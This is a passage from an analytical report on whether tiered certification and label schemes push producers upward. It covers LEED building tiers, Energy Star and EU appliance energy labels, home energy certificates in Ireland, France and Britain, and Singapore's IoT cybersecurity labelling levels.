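Their text reports 798 more buildings than expected at the lowest scores of the four tiers, or 15.2% of the total, using the version that leaves out one score. In their main table, which leaves out two, the excess is 942 buildings, or 18.0%. Leaving out more scores removes more of the tall columns near the thresholds, which lowers the curve there and makes the excess above it look larger. The text then adds 215 buildings at the second-lowest scores, again from the more cautious one-score version, to reach a total of "almost 19 percent". (It gives the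 215 as 3.7% of projects, but they are 4.1%.) The main table's figures would give a total of 27%.

Both versions of the curve have a flaw that is visible in the scores around Gold. The last column uses a cruder alternative, a straight line between the counts at 36 and 41 points.

| Points | Actual buildings | Curve leaving out two scores | Curve leaving out one score | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
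| 36 | 289 | 317 | 354 | 289 |
| 37 | 150 | 231 | 227 | 289 |
| 38 | 48 | 151 | 155 | 288 |
| 39 (Gold) | 523 | 147 | 205 | 288 |
| 40 | 437 | 223 | 326 | 287 |
| 41 | 287 | 325 | 380 | 287 |

The curves are meant to show how buildings would score without thresholds, yet both dip around 38 and 39 points, and nothing about green building would make those scores rare. The dip probably arises because the smoothing only partly fills the gap left by the omitted scores. The dip makes the excess at 39 look too large.

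The curves also place most of the missing buildings above the Gold threshold, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion. In the main table, 590 more buildings than expected scored 39 or 40, while 209 fewer than expected scored between 36 and 38, and 911 fewer scored between 41 and 51. Taken literally, this would mean that many builders stopped at Gold when they would otherwise have gone further. The real average score was 37.0, compared with 38.8 on the main curve and 37.8 on the cautious one. Since both curves give higher average scores without thresholds, they can't show that thresholds raised scores overall. They aren't good evidence that thresholds lowered scores either, because the dips distort the comparison.

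The straight line gives a more believable result. It implies that 379 buildings are missing at 37 and 38 points and that 385 extra ones scored 39 or 40. These numbers nearly match, as they should if builders just short of Gold found another point or two. Adding the same estimates for Silver and Platinum brings the totals to about 695 missing and 740 extra, or 13% to 14% of all the buildings. The calculation can't include the lowest tier, because buildings with fewer than 26 points don't get a certificate and so hardly appear in the data.

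By this estimate, about one building in seven moved up, close to Matisoff and colleagues' figure, but each of those gained only about two points out of 69. Their estimate of the total gain, 1,570 to 4,190 points, averages less than one point per building. The net effect could be even smaller, because a straight line over so short a range would miss any builder who stopped at 39 but would otherwise have reached 45.

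Some of the extra points may also reflect paperwork. A team with 38 points after the review, just below a threshold, has a strong reason to appeal a rejected credit, while a team with 44 might not bother. The first building would then score higher than an identical one whose team had no threshold within reach.

### How builders respond to their neighbours

A tier may be worth less to a builder when many nearby buildings already have it. Rysman and colleagues tested this with 6,834 commercial buildings that earned certification between 2000 and 2014. Of these, 18% were Certified, 33% Silver, 42% Gold and 7% Platinum. The researchers divided the country into 625 local markets by postcode and compared each building's tier with the average tier of buildings certified earlier in the same market.

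When all the earlier buildings had the lowest tier, the next builder had an estimated 83% chance of choosing a tier above the local average. When the earlier buildings averaged Gold, the chance was 34%. Some of this difference would appear even if builders ignored each other, because a run of high tiers is likely to be followed by something lower. To account for this, the researchers simulated builders who shared local conditions but ignored their neighbours. The pattern was about 70% as strong in the simulation as in the actual data, which leaves a modest but real tendency for builders to choose a different tier from their neighbours.

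This tendency explains only 0.58% of the variation in the choice of tier. In their summary, Rysman and colleagues attribute 3.5% of the variation to observed factors, and 16.5% of that portion to this tendency. Unmeasured features of the local market account for 54% of the total variation, and unmeasured features of the individual building for 41%. The tendency also does not always favour greener buildings, since a builder surrounded by Gold buildings may choose Silver to stand out or save money.

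Competition might still push builders to higher standards over time. *In the LEED*, by Flowers, Matisoff and Noonan, argues that a voluntary scheme can set off a race to the top, although earlier research suggested that late joiners tend to make only symbolic efforts. Rysman and colleagues' estimates partly fit this argument, since builders chose gradually higher tiers from 2004 to 2011 before the rise levelled off. But points may also have become cheaper to earn as builders gained experience, which would have raised tiers without any race.

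### A simulated LEED with two tiers

Rysman and colleagues also used their model to simulate the same buildings under a version of LEED with only two tiers. They numbered the existing tiers from 1 to 4 and tried three cutoffs between the low and high tiers.

| Design | Buildings that move up to the high tier | Mean level |
|---|---|---|
| Four tiers, as in reality | None | 2.39 |
| Two tiers, high tier starts at Silver | 106 of 1,217 | 1.84 |
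| Two tiers, high tier starts at Gold | 128 of 3,475 | 2.02 |
| Two tiers, high tier starts at Platinum | 153 of 6,317 | 1.29 |

In the model, having fewer tiers lowers the local average, which makes a high tier more attractive, so some buildings move up wherever the line is set. The mean level still falls in every case, but it falls least when the line is at Gold. Silver is so easy that a line there loses the extra effort of builders who would have gone for Gold, while Platinum is too hard for most builders to attempt.

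The drop comes almost entirely from assuming that every building does the minimum for its tier. With the line at Gold, the 2,258 Silver buildings would lose the reason for their extra work and fall to level 1 unless they moved up, and the 517 Platinum buildings would fall to level 3. Together they would lose up to 2,775 levels. The 128 buildings that move up would gain at most two levels each, or 256 in total.

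Builders don't always do the minimum. In Matisoff and colleagues' data, about half of the Silver and Gold buildings scored at least two points more than they needed. Some owners of Silver buildings would presumably keep features that save them money even without the tier. But even if only a tenth of the assumed cuts took place, they would outweigh the gains.

The simulation therefore gives some support to having several tiers. It suggests that removing the middle ones would reduce effort overall, because the decrease at many buildings would outweigh the increase at a few. Rysman and colleagues note that, by the same logic, the Council should add tiers or simply publish the points. The simulation keeps the number of applicants fixed, so it can't show whether an easier or harder scheme would attract different builders.

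### Did certified buildings use less energy?

*Does LEED Certification Save Energy?* (Clay, Severnini and Sun, 2021), the most careful test of that question, follows US federal buildings through their renovation. The government had energy bills for these buildings going back to 1990, so the researchers could compare each building's energy use with its own past use.

Clay and colleagues matched each of 60 buildings that earned LEED certification after a retrofit with five uncertified federal buildings of similar size and earlier energy use. They then compared changes in energy use per square foot between the two groups, adjusting for weather. On average, the certified buildings used 3.0% less energy per square foot than they would have without certification, but the plausible range was from a 12.0% saving to a 6.0% increase. The result rules out large average savings in these buildings, but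 not modest ones. They also mention a study with a similar method that found no effect among commercial buildings in Phoenix.

Part of the explanation is that the uncertified buildings also improved. Energy use fell in both groups from about 2010, when the Obama administration was pressing all federal agencies to save energy, and about a third of the buildings installed efficiency measures whether or not they sought LEED. Energy use appeared to rise again after LEED's period for collecting performance data ended, but the rise was small enough to be chance.

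Among certified buildings, an energy score one standard deviation higher was associated with 12.6% lower energy use, worth roughly $100,000 a year in a building of 400,000 square feet. But a water score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6.3% more energy use. Clay and colleagues think managers with fixed budgets spent money on water features that would otherwise have gone to saving energy. Some water-saving equipment may also use electricity.

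The sample had too few buildings to compare Silver with Gold or Platinum. It is also unusual for a voluntary scheme, because the government had chosen LEED to meet its own energy goals. Private developers might behave differently, whether they pay the energy bills or only want the certification.

### How cheap points weaken the tiers

A building can earn a high LEED tier with little work on energy. In v4, 77 of the 110 points lie outside the energy category, and Gold requires 60. The 2009 version for existing buildings, used for more than half of the buildings in Clay and colleagues' sample, gives up to 15 points for alternatives to commuting by car, such as bus lines and shuttles. An office whose staff already arrive by bus could probably collect some of these without making the building more energy-efficient. Hiring a LEED-accredited professional also earns a point.

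Zarghami and Ahmad studied how builders collect points, using the v4 scorecards of 1,248 new American buildings. On average, buildings earned 80% of the innovation points but only 52% of the energy points and 41% of the materials points. More than a fifth earned 20% or less of the points for location and transport. The researchers also found that some features can earn points twice. A white roof, for example, counts towards both reducing urban heat and saving energy.

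They describe this as point-chasing, in which builders look for whatever is easiest to earn. The averages fit that description less well than one might expect. Innovation offers only six points, so even a builder who earns most of them gets less than five. Multiplying each category's points by the average share that buildings earned gives a total of about 55. Energy supplies 17 of those points, or 31%, which is almost exactly its share of the points available. Energy also appears in all five combinations that Zarghami and Ahmad link to high scores. The typical builder doesn't seem to avoid energy work, though some surely do.

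So there must be another reason certified buildings save less energy than their scores suggest. For new buildings, LEED bases its energy score on a simulation, which can differ from how people use the building once they move in. The calculated figure on an Irish home energy certificate can be off for the same reason.

### Studies that do find savings

The most favourable figures come from buildings whose owners chose to share their data. The National Academies report that an early study of 121 LEED buildings found that the typical one used 24% less energy than the national average for commercial buildings. The Council's own analysis of 195 buildings, described in FMLink's *USGBC analysis shows LEED buildings achieving top-level energy performance*, found a gap of 47%, based partly on data that owners had volunteered. Owners with high energy bills have less reason to volunteer their data,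 and a national average includes many old buildings.

City laws that require owners to report their energy use largely avoid the first problem. *Energy and Greenhouse Gas Savings for LEED-Certified US Office Buildings* (2021) used such reports for 4,417 offices in ten cities, 551 of them LEED-certified. The LEED offices used 11% less energy on site than other offices in the same cities. The saving was 7% after counting the fuel that power stations burn to supply the offices, and it rose to 10% when the LEED offices were compared only with newer ones. These savings are well below the 25% to 30% that supporters had projected, but they are statistically significant.

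This study also compared the tiers. Gold offices showed a significant saving but Silver offices did not, and Platinum offices saved no more than Gold ones. For gas and other fuels burned on site, however, savings rose steadily from 16% for Silver to 27% for Gold and 42% for Platinum. Higher-tier offices seem to have replaced some of that fuel with electricity, which may lower their emissions later if power grids become cleaner.

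Unlike Clay and colleagues, the ten-city study found little or no link between a building's energy points and its measured savings. One reason may be the way LEED scores existing offices, which made up most of the ten-city sample. Their energy points depend on an Energy Star score, which is based partly on what owners report about how people use the building. The researchers consider this part of the score unreliable and easy to manipulate. Clay and colleagues also had the advantage of data from before each building was certified, while the ten-city data cover only 2016.

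An average saving of 7% falls within Clay and colleagues' range. But the ten-city figures can't show that LEED caused the saving, because owners of efficient offices may be more likely to apply. Results also vary by city and building type. In *Energy performance of LEED-certified buildings from 2015 Chicago benchmarking data*, Scofield and Doane found that LEED buildings used about 10% less energy on site, but there was no saving once energy used at power stations was counted. By that second measure, LEED schools used 17% more energy than other schools.

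### The rush before stricter rules

A scheme can also raise its standards by tightening the requirements for every tier. The Council does this with each new version of LEED, but it gives builders notice and lets them register under the old rules until a deadline. In 2016 the Council's members also voted to tighten the minimum energy requirement. According to Clay and colleagues, the required simulated improvement rose from 10% to 18% for new buildings and from 5% to 14% for major renovations.

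The Council moved the deadline for registering under the 2009 rules from June 2015 to October 31, 2016 because the industry had asked for more time, as Building Design+Construction's *USGBC pushes back LEED v4 deadline* reports. In *Avoidance Behavior Due to More Stringent Environmental Standards*, an undergraduate thesis at Oberlin College, Tu (2021) found that the number of applicants jumped in October 2016 and fell sharply once the stricter rules applied. Those who applied in the rush were more likely than others to receive the lowest tier, and most of the rush came from individually owned projects.

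Tu concludes that many applicants were avoiding the new standard and wanted a certificate for little effort. The jump is plausible, but the motive is less certain. A builder who had already designed a project around the old rules would register before the deadline even if the new ones were no harder, to avoid redesigning it. The excess of lowest-tier buildings fits Tu's reading better, although small owners may have chosen that tier because they had less money. This is an undergraduate thesis, so it deserves less weight than the studies above until someone replicates it.

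Projects registered by the 2016 deadline could still earn certification under the old rules until June 2022, after the Council extended the cutoff by a year because of the pandemic, according to Building Design+Construction's *Deadline extension LEED 2009 project certifications*. Buildings also keep their tier when the standard rises. A tenant comparing two Gold buildings in 2022 could therefore have been comparing buildings certified under different standards without knowing it.

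### A harder Platinum in LEED v5

The same incentive exists today. The Council released LEED v5 on April 28, 2025, as the trade publication BuildingGreen reported. In April 2026, with registration under v4 due to close that June, the consultancy The Green Engineer (2026) advised clients that registering under the old version was cheaper and brought "often higher certification outcomes". A month later, the Council extended the deadline by a year. The Canada Green Building Council's *LEED v4/4.1 Registration Extension and Updates to Sunset Dates* (CAGBC, 2026) says that new commercial projects can register under the old rules until June 30, 2027 and earn certification under them until June 30, 2033, two decades after v4 came out. It cites supply problems, financing and uncertain regulation as the reasons. These may well be genuine, but the extension also keeps the easier route open longer.

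LEED v5 keeps the same point thresholds, according to the consultancy BEE Inc, but 80 points are no longer enough for Platinum. The American Institute of Architects' *What you should know about LEED version 5* lists the extra conditions. A Platinum project must be fully electrified, run on renewable energy, use energy very efficiently, and have low embodied carbon (the emissions from making its materials and constructing it). Half of the credits in v5 address carbon.

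For Platinum, this stops builders from making up for a gas boiler with points for bicycle racks. Builders who aim for Silver or Gold can still trade one kind of point for another. BuildingGreen's *LEED v5* adds that they can now earn energy points more easily without running a simulation. According to Gulf Construction's *USGBC opens LEED v5 certification*, the Council says it designed the new version to "expand access".

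The new conditions will directly affect relatively few buildings. Platinum made up 7% of the commercial buildings that Rysman and colleagues studied, and CommercialSearch's *How LEED Certification Fared in the Office Sector in 2025* counted 36 Platinum office projects that year. Some builders who would have reached 80 points under v4 may now pay for electrification, and others may settle for Gold. We can't tell from the early certifications which response is more common, because they come from a trial of the version for existing buildings. Just over 20 early adopters earned a certificate in that trial, and owners who volunteer for a trial are probably among the keenest.

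## Do energy efficiency grades pull products upward?

A builder can reach LEED Gold with weak energy performance by collecting points in other categories. This is harder to do with appliance energy labels, because they mainly grade how much electricity a product uses for its size. The labels also apply to mass-produced goods, so redesigning one model changes every unit of that model the manufacturer goes on to sell.

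However, neither of the two main labels discussed here is both voluntary and tiered. The European Union's energy label has several classes but is mandatory, so it can show how grades affect products but not which manufacturers would have volunteered. Energy Star is voluntary but has only one level.

### Refrigerators at the Energy Star line

US law limits how much electricity each refrigerator model may use, and to earn the Energy Star label a model must use a fixed percentage less than that limit. Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, plotted the efficiency of full-size models on sale in the United States from 2003 to 2011. Most were either just within the legal limit or exactly at the Energy Star requirement. Each manufacturer tended to sell both kinds, so the pattern didn't come from some manufacturers specialising in efficient models.

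The Environmental Protection Agency, which runs Energy Star, tightened the program's threshold twice in that period, from 10% below the legal limit to 15% in January 2004 and to 20% in April 2008. The agency usually announces a change exactly a year ahead. Manufacturers introduced models that met the new requirement during the year of the announcement and dropped the old ones after it took effect. Between changes, the cluster of models at the legal limit tended to shrink while the cluster at the Energy Star threshold grew.

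Models clustered at the Energy Star requirement again after each of its two changes, which is hard to explain unless the requirement was drawing products up. But the same data suggest that manufacturers stopped there, since few models did better than required except when a stricter requirement was on its way. If manufacturers could bring out models at the 20% level within a year of hearing about it, they could probably have sold some earlier had there been a mark to earn. This looks like the crowding out of high quality that Houde warned of, which happens when enough buyers rely on the mark. Manufacturers may also hold back improvements so that the agency won't tighten the requirement. Either way, further progress depended heavily on the agency tightening it.

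The efficiency figures call for some caution because they come from the manufacturers. For most of Energy Star's history, manufacturers could certify products by sending the agency a list of qualifying models. This cost them almost nothing because the law already required them to measure their products' electricity use. In 2010, after government auditors found the scheme too lenient, the agency introduced independent testing. Houde reports that some manufacturers still only submit a list under the later system, so the American Action Forum oversimplifies when it describes Energy Star as independently checked. A few refrigerator models lost their certification in 2010 because a faulty test procedure had understated their electricity use.

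### What else manufacturers changed

Certified refrigerators differed from the others in more than electricity use.

| Average or share of models | Never certified | Certified at 15% | Certified at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use per year | 615 kWh | 538 kWh | 504 kWh |
| Adjusted volume | 26.2 cubic feet | 27.3 cubic feet | 27.6 cubic feet |
| Ice maker | 40% | 61% | 71% |
| Stainless steel finish | 9% | 16% | 25% |
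| Suggested retail price | $1,540 | $1,793 | $1,719 |

Volume and ice makers matter because both the legal limit and the Energy Star threshold depend on them. Suppose the limit is 650 kWh for a large model with an ice maker and 480 kWh for a small plain one. The large model earns the label at 520 kWh, while a small one that uses 480 kWh doesn't. The label therefore identifies refrigerators that are efficient for their type, not necessarily those that use little electricity. On average, certified models still used less electricity, despite being slightly larger.

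Energy efficiency rules can make products worse. Hyland and colleagues describe research by Ito and Sallee on Japanese fuel economy standards, which are looser for heavier cars. Manufacturers responded by making about 10% of vehicles heavier.

Manufacturers seem to combine efficiency with largely unrelated features that richer buyers want, such as a steel finish, so the difference of roughly $180 to $250 in suggested price is a poor measure of the label's own value. To isolate that value, Houde used the April 2008 change, when 1,193 models at one large retailer lost the label although the models themselves had not changed. Relative to other models, their suggested prices fell by 1.7% to 5.9% and the prices customers paid fell by 0.9% to 2.9%.

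The smaller of these effects depends on which models are compared. Other models became more expensive, while those that lost the label had no sudden drop in price. When Houde leaves never-certified models out of the comparison, the effect on prices paid is too small to distinguish from chance in three of four versions of the analysis. After adding two other comparisons, one of them between models identical except for their energy use, Houde estimates the premium at 1% to 6%. This matches earlier estimates that buyers would pay $16 to $75 for the label. Some of those buyers paid far more than the value of the electricity they could expect to save.

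### A longer scale for washing machines

If manufacturers improve a product only until it meets a single threshold, a scale with more thresholds may lead them to improve it further. *Energy labels in the European Union* (Kesselring, 2025) tests this with washing machines. The European label shows a machine's electricity use as well as its class, so a buyer who read the number would have no reason to prefer a machine just inside a class to a nearly identical one just outside. If sales cluster at the class thresholds, many buyers must be relying on the letter grade.

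Sales were strongly concentrated around the thresholds. Houde counts each refrigerator model once, however many people bought it, whereas Kesselring looks at sales. Kesselring finds that sales became concentrated both because manufacturers redesigned machines and because buyers switched to machines already in a better class.

Some of the change was local, as existing kinds of machine crossed a nearby threshold, but a new segment of the market also formed at the highest threshold. In contrast, few American refrigerator models went beyond their label's single threshold. The comparison is loose because the products, the countries and the legal status of the labels all differ, but it agrees with the simulation by Rysman and colleagues, in which removing LEED's middle tiers reduced builders' effort.

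Kesselring found no evidence that manufacturers charged more for products in a better class, and argues that competition prevented it. In Fischer and Lyon's model, by contrast, firms aim for the top tier because it brings a higher price. Washing machine manufacturers may have aimed for the top class to avoid losing customers to rivals. If so, a tier can draw firms upward without a price premium, as long as enough buyers notice the grade and can easily buy from someone else.

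### How A+ became the worst grade in the shop

The energy label eventually stopped separating efficient refrigerators from inefficient ones. *How Effective are Energy Labels?* (Doganoglu, Grzybowski and Verboven, 2025) traces its history. Refrigerators have carried classes from A to G since 1995. As they improved, so many reached class A that it no longer identified the best, and minimum standards removed the lowest classes for some products. The EU then added A+, A++ and A+++, and from December 2011 every label had to use these classes where they applied. Within a decade, most refrigerators were in the new classes.

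Products crowded into the top grades because they improved while the names of the grades stayed the same. People often call this grade inflation, but in schools that term refers to teachers marking more generously. The crowding is a sign of progress, though it doesn't show how much of that progress the label caused. It also made the label misleading, because A+ sounds like an excellent grade but by 2019 was the worst that buyers commonly saw. As in Harbaugh and colleagues' model, a buyer who doesn't know how hard a grade is to earn can't learn much from it.

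On March 1, 2021, the EU put refrigerators, washing machines, dishwashers and electronic displays back on a scale from A to G. It set the new thresholds so that class A would be empty at first and classes B and C nearly empty, to leave manufacturers something to aim for. A refrigerator that had been A+++ could fall anywhere from B to F. Sales data from Doganoglu and colleagues for Belgium, France, Germany and Poland from 2019 through 2022 show where refrigerators stood on each scale.

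| | Old scale | Scale since March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Classes common enough to analyse | A+++, A++, A+ | C, D, E, F, G |
| Classes too rare to analyse | A, B, C, D | A, B |

The new scale spread the same market over five classes instead of three. The top two classes were still rare at the end of 2022. Germany had the most sales in the old A++ and A+++ classes and later in the new C, D and E classes, while France lagged behind.

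Shops had 14 working days to replace the old labels, except on some discontinued models, which could keep them until November 30, 2021. Energy Star also withdraws its mark from models that no longer qualify, whereas LEED buildings keep their old tier.

### The new label compared with a ban or a tax

Doganoglu and colleagues examined whether the reset saved electricity, starting with what people bought. Between March 2021 and December 2022, the average electricity use of refrigerators sold fell by 3.3% in France, 3.4% in Germany, 3.5% in Poland and 4.2% in Belgium, after adjusting for size and other features. They don't credit the new label with this decline, because stricter minimum standards took effect on the same day as the label, the method of measuring electricity use changed, and electricity prices rose.

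They therefore built a model of how buyers weigh a refrigerator's price and features against its electricity use over 15 years, as indicated by its class. Efficient models usually cost more to buy. In Germany, the average A+++ refrigerator cost €733 and the average A+ one €420. Adding 15 years of electricity brought the totals to €1,534 and €1,585. These averages cover different kinds of refrigerators, so they don't show what a better class saves on any one model. According to the model of buyers' choices, buyers in all four countries gave future electricity costs too little weight, but less so under the new label.

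The researchers then used the model to estimate the effects of different policies. For the new label, they took the refrigerators on sale in February 2021, the last month of the old scale, and gave them their new classes a month early. For the ban, they removed classes F and G and replaced those refrigerators with hypothetical class E versions. They also modelled a charge on refrigerators that use more electricity than average, combined with a subsidy for those that use less. One version of this policy corrects only for buyers' neglect of electricity costs, and another also accounts for the harm from carbon emissions.

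| Reduction in average electricity use | Belgium | France | Germany | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New label alone | 1.8% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Charge and subsidy, for neglected costs | 4.7% | 3.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Charge and subsidy, also for emissions | 6.0% | 4.5% | 6.0% | 3.2% |
| Ban on classes F and G | 12.7% | 15.5% | 9.6% | 13.5% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the label. The label's simulation holds the range of refrigerators fixed, so it leaves out any redesign that the empty top classes might have encouraged, and redesign was part of how the older label worked for washing machines. In the ban's simulation, by contrast, manufacturers replace every model that disappears with a class E version. Still, redesign would have to multiply the label's saving more than fourfold in Germany, and 22-fold in France, to match the ban, which seems unlikely.

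The ban would bring savings but also raise prices by 6.4% to 9.4%, because it would remove the cheapest refrigerators. Doganoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in eight European countries in which such a removal most harmed people who know little about energy, though not necessarily poor people. They also cite Houde and Myers (2026), who found that a minimum standard for refrigerators in the United States left people better off than a tax with the same environmental effect.

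A label alone doesn't legally require manufacturers to improve a G-rated product. A ban on F and G does, but it gives them no reason to go beyond E. Grades can also help governments set a minimum standard. Since April 2018, landlords in England and Wales have been able to start a new tenancy only if the home's energy certificate shows band E or better, according to the online appendix to *The Simpler the Better?* by Sejas-Portillo, Moro and Stowasser. This rule would have been hard to write into law before the certificates existed.

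### Better homes or generous assessors?

Laboratories measure the energy use of refrigerators, but a home's energy certificate depends on an assessor who records its features during a visit and enters them into software. Homes that cluster just inside a grade may therefore have better insulation, or their assessors may simply have been more lenient.

In Ireland, Hyland and colleagues examined 77,444 homes sold between 2010 and 2015. They found more homes than expected on the favourable side of every grade line. The largest excess was 817 homes, at the line between C3 and D1. The excess was always more pronounced where the letter changed than between grades with the same letter, such as C1 and C2. Their estimates for all 12 lines add up to about 3,400 excess homes, or 4.4% of the total.

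They blame the assessors, partly because bunching was strongest among existing homes. A developer can easily adjust the design of a new home to reach a better grade, but the owner of an old one gets no retest after a disappointing result. Bunching was also absent from certificates for social housing, where landlords don't use a better grade to charge more, so a quirk of the software is an unlikely cause. But its absence there doesn't show whether assessors or owners cause the bunching elsewhere, because a social landlord has little reason either to seek a generous assessment or to make a small improvement for the sake of the grade.

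Puzzlingly, Hyland and colleagues found that buyers often paid no more for one grade than for the grade below it, though they paid less for the worst grade. Assessors charge a flat fee, so they don't gain directly from a higher sale price. Hyland and colleagues suggest that sellers believe a better grade will raise the sale price, and that assessors please sellers to win more work.

Collins and Curtis (2018) reach a different conclusion in *Bunching of residential building energy performance certificates at threshold values*, which studies Irish homes whose owners received grants for energy improvements. Each home has one rating for its condition before the work and one for after. Only the after-work ratings bunched on the favourable side of the grade thresholds, with an excess of 5,106 homes, or about 4.5%. The software shows the grade as the assessor enters data, so an assessor could tell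 an owner that a few cheap changes would lift the home into the next grade. Hyland and colleagues thought owners got no such warning.

The two ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because a generous assessor would also produce smoothly spread earlier ratings and bunched later ones. The assessor estimates the earlier rating after the work is finished, and nobody has a reason to inflate it, since the grant doesn't depend on it.

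Collins and Curtis also looked for signs of cheating. Among assessors with at least 300 assessments, none stood out for placing homes just inside a grade, and bunching wasn't consistently linked to concentration in the local assessment market. This is evidence against cheating by a few assessors, but not against slight generosity by many. Of the features they checked, only low-energy lighting was noticeably more common just inside the lines. Collins and Curtis take this as a sign that owners changed their light bulbs, which is cheap and easy. But the share of low-energy lighting is also one of the entries an assessor could change with little risk of discovery, and they acknowledge that only home inspections could show which explanation is right. Even if owners did change their bulbs, that is a small improvement for a grade based mainly on heating.

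French evidence points more firmly to the assessors. Lu and Spaenjers (2025) find that French homes also cluster just inside the grade thresholds, at least partly because certified technicians intentionally misreported energy use. An earlier version, *Energy Labels, House Prices, and Efficiency Misreporting* (Lu and Spaenjers, 2023), estimates that technicians who misreported understated energy use by an average of 0.7% to 1.9% of the threshold. At a threshold of 250 kWh per square metre, that would be about 2 to 5 kWh. The energy use shown on the certificates is still roughly accurate, but the letter grade may be wrong for homes near a threshold.

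A certificate can also improve without any action by the owner or assessor. *EPC Mirage* (2026) points out that some ratings depend on carbon emissions. As power stations become cleaner, a home that uses electricity can get a better certificate.

### How many British sellers improved their homes

The best evidence of real improvements comes from Britain, where the certificate shows both a score from 1 to 100 and a coloured band from A to G. A score of 68 puts a home in band D, and 69 puts it in band C. *The Simpler the Better?* (Sejas-Portillo, Moro and Stowasser, 2025) used more than 7 million sales to compare homes just on either side of the band boundaries, and found that prices jumped there even though the score differed by only one point. A London School of Economics summary, *UK home buyers are overpaying for properties with higher energy efficiency rating* (2025), puts the jump at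 £1,100 to £8,500, depending on the boundary.

Sellers whose homes were just short of a higher grade were up to almost 20% more likely to make energy improvements before selling, and on average they gained between £5,850 and £21,602 after costs. Comerford, Moro and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging the motivational effects of labels*, had already proposed that energy audits use sellers' desire to reach a higher grade.

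The 20% is a relative figure, and the absolute effect is small. In the online appendix, the estimated difference is about 0.8 percentage points at the line between F and E, 0.3 points between E and D, and 0.1 points between D and C. There was no clear difference between G and F or between C and B. The difference between B and A was larger, at 1 to 2 points, but only about 600 of the homes were in band A. If the sellers of every home up to three points short of the F/E, E/D and D/C lines responded as strongly as those with homes right beside the lines, there would be roughly 2,000 extra improvements among some 766,000 sales. Given the profits, it is surprising that so few sellers made improvements to reach the next band.

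Even those 2,000 may not all be a gain. The researchers compare sellers just below a line with sellers just above it, so some of the gap may come from sellers above the line doing less. A seller who has just reached band C, for example, needs 12 more points before the colour changes again. LSE quotes the researchers as saying that a drop in incentives above the line at least partly offsets the benefit.

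The line between F and E had the largest effect of the three, and band E is also the legal minimum for rented homes. Some of these sellers may have improved their homes because a landlord couldn't otherwise have let them, so part of the effect may be due to the law rather than the grade.

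## Do security labels move device makers above the lowest level?

Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme is closer to tiered voluntary safety certification than energy labels are, because it has four levels and is voluntary for every product it covers except home routers, which must reach at least Level 1 to be sold in Singapore. Makers choose which level to apply for. The country's Cyber Security Agency launched the scheme in October 2020 for Wi-Fi routers and smart home hubs, and opened it three months later to all internet-connected consumer devices, such as cameras, door locks and lights.

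### Where testing begins

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* (2025) sets out the requirements, and each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. Level 2 uses a European standard for connected devices, ETSI EN 303 645. The fees are in Singapore dollars and come from the agency's *CLS(IoT) Updates*. Makers pay them to the agency and hire the laboratory themselves.

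| Level | What the maker must show | What the laboratory does | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No universal default passwords, a way to report flaws, software updates | Reads the maker's evidence | 57 |
| 2 | Everything mandatory in the European standard | Reads the maker's evidence | 142 |
| 3 | Eight practices for designing and maintaining a secure device | Also scans the software for known flaws and malware | 633 |
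| 4 | Nothing further on paper | Also checks the device against the maker's declaration and tries to break into it | 2,347 |

Before awarding a Level 1 or 2 label, the agency reviews the maker's evidence, and since April 2025 an approved laboratory has had to read it first. The agency slightly understates these checks when it describes both levels as resting solely on the maker's declaration. But the evidence can consist of screenshots and extracts from the maker's own documents, and nobody tests the device.

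Testing begins at Level 3, where the laboratory spends three to five working days scanning the software. The laboratory checks that the device has the protections its maker declared only at Level 4. If it discovers a false declaration, it must tell the agency, which can take action against the maker. A maker that has exaggerated therefore has a reason besides cost to stay at Level 1 or 2. This could produce adverse selection within the scheme, though nobody seems to have checked whether careless makers are more common at the lower levels.

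Level 4 is not especially demanding either. The laboratory must spend at least four days on attacks it designs itself, and the device passes if it finds no critical or significant weakness. The agency says this should show that the device can resist a basic attacker, not every attack.

### How many makers go higher

In *Security in the Billions*, a report for the Atlantic Council, Mitchell, Rowley and colleagues counted 176 labels in July 2022. Of these, 148 were at Level 1, 16 at Level 2 and 10 at Level 4. They found that no maker was choosing Level 3 and suggested that the agency might drop it. Three months later, the agency's slides, *Transforming Mindsets, Harmonising Standards* (Lim, 2022), reported a total of more than 200 devices, with 84% of applications at Level 1, the same share as in July.

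Routers explain only part of this. In Lim's chart, hubs, sensors, switches and lighting make up 33% of devices, appliances 10% and other products 4%, which leaves 53% for routers. If the share was the same in July, about 93 labels were for routers and 83 were for products that makers could have sold without one. Even if all 28 labels above Level 1 were for those 83 products, makers would still have chosen the lowest level for the other 55, or two thirds.

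Level 1 may still have improved some devices. Lim reports that first-time applicants took an average of 60 days to get a Level 1 label, compared with two days for experienced ones, because newcomers needed time to make engineering changes and set up product support. Some of the 60 days was surely paperwork, and the average doesn't separate out routers, for which the label was mandatory. But the gap suggests that Level 1 was more than a formality for firms that had never thought about default passwords.

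Lim also says, without giving figures, that makers were applying for higher levels after obtaining Level 1. A few clearly did more than they had to. By October 2022, three ASUS routers had received Finland's security label based on their Singapore labels. To qualify this way, they needed Level 3 or 4 in Singapore, where the law then required only Level 1. The camera maker i-Pro obtained Level 4 for a network camera in December 2023, according to the agency's entry for the *i-Pro WV-S8543L* (2023), although it could have sold the camera without a label.

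The agency's *CLS Full Product List* contained 897 active and archived products in late November 2026, but it gives no totals by level, product type or year, so there is no current equivalent of the 2022 count. The newest entries are the best available indication of current levels, and they can be compared with the newest entries on an earlier version of the list, the agency's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* product page from March 2025.

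| Date | Total | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 176 | 84% at Level 1 |
| October 2022 | More than 200 | 84% at Level 1 |
| March 2025 | 463 | Ten newest: all at Level 1 |
| November 2026 | 897, including archived | Ten newest: two at Level 1, six at Level 2, two at Level 4 |

The totals may not be comparable, because it is unclear whether the earlier list includes archived products. The ten newest products in each list are also a poor sample. TP-Link made all ten in the 2025 list, and eight of them were cameras. In the 2026 list, nine of the ten were routers or similar Wi-Fi equipment, five of them from ASUS.

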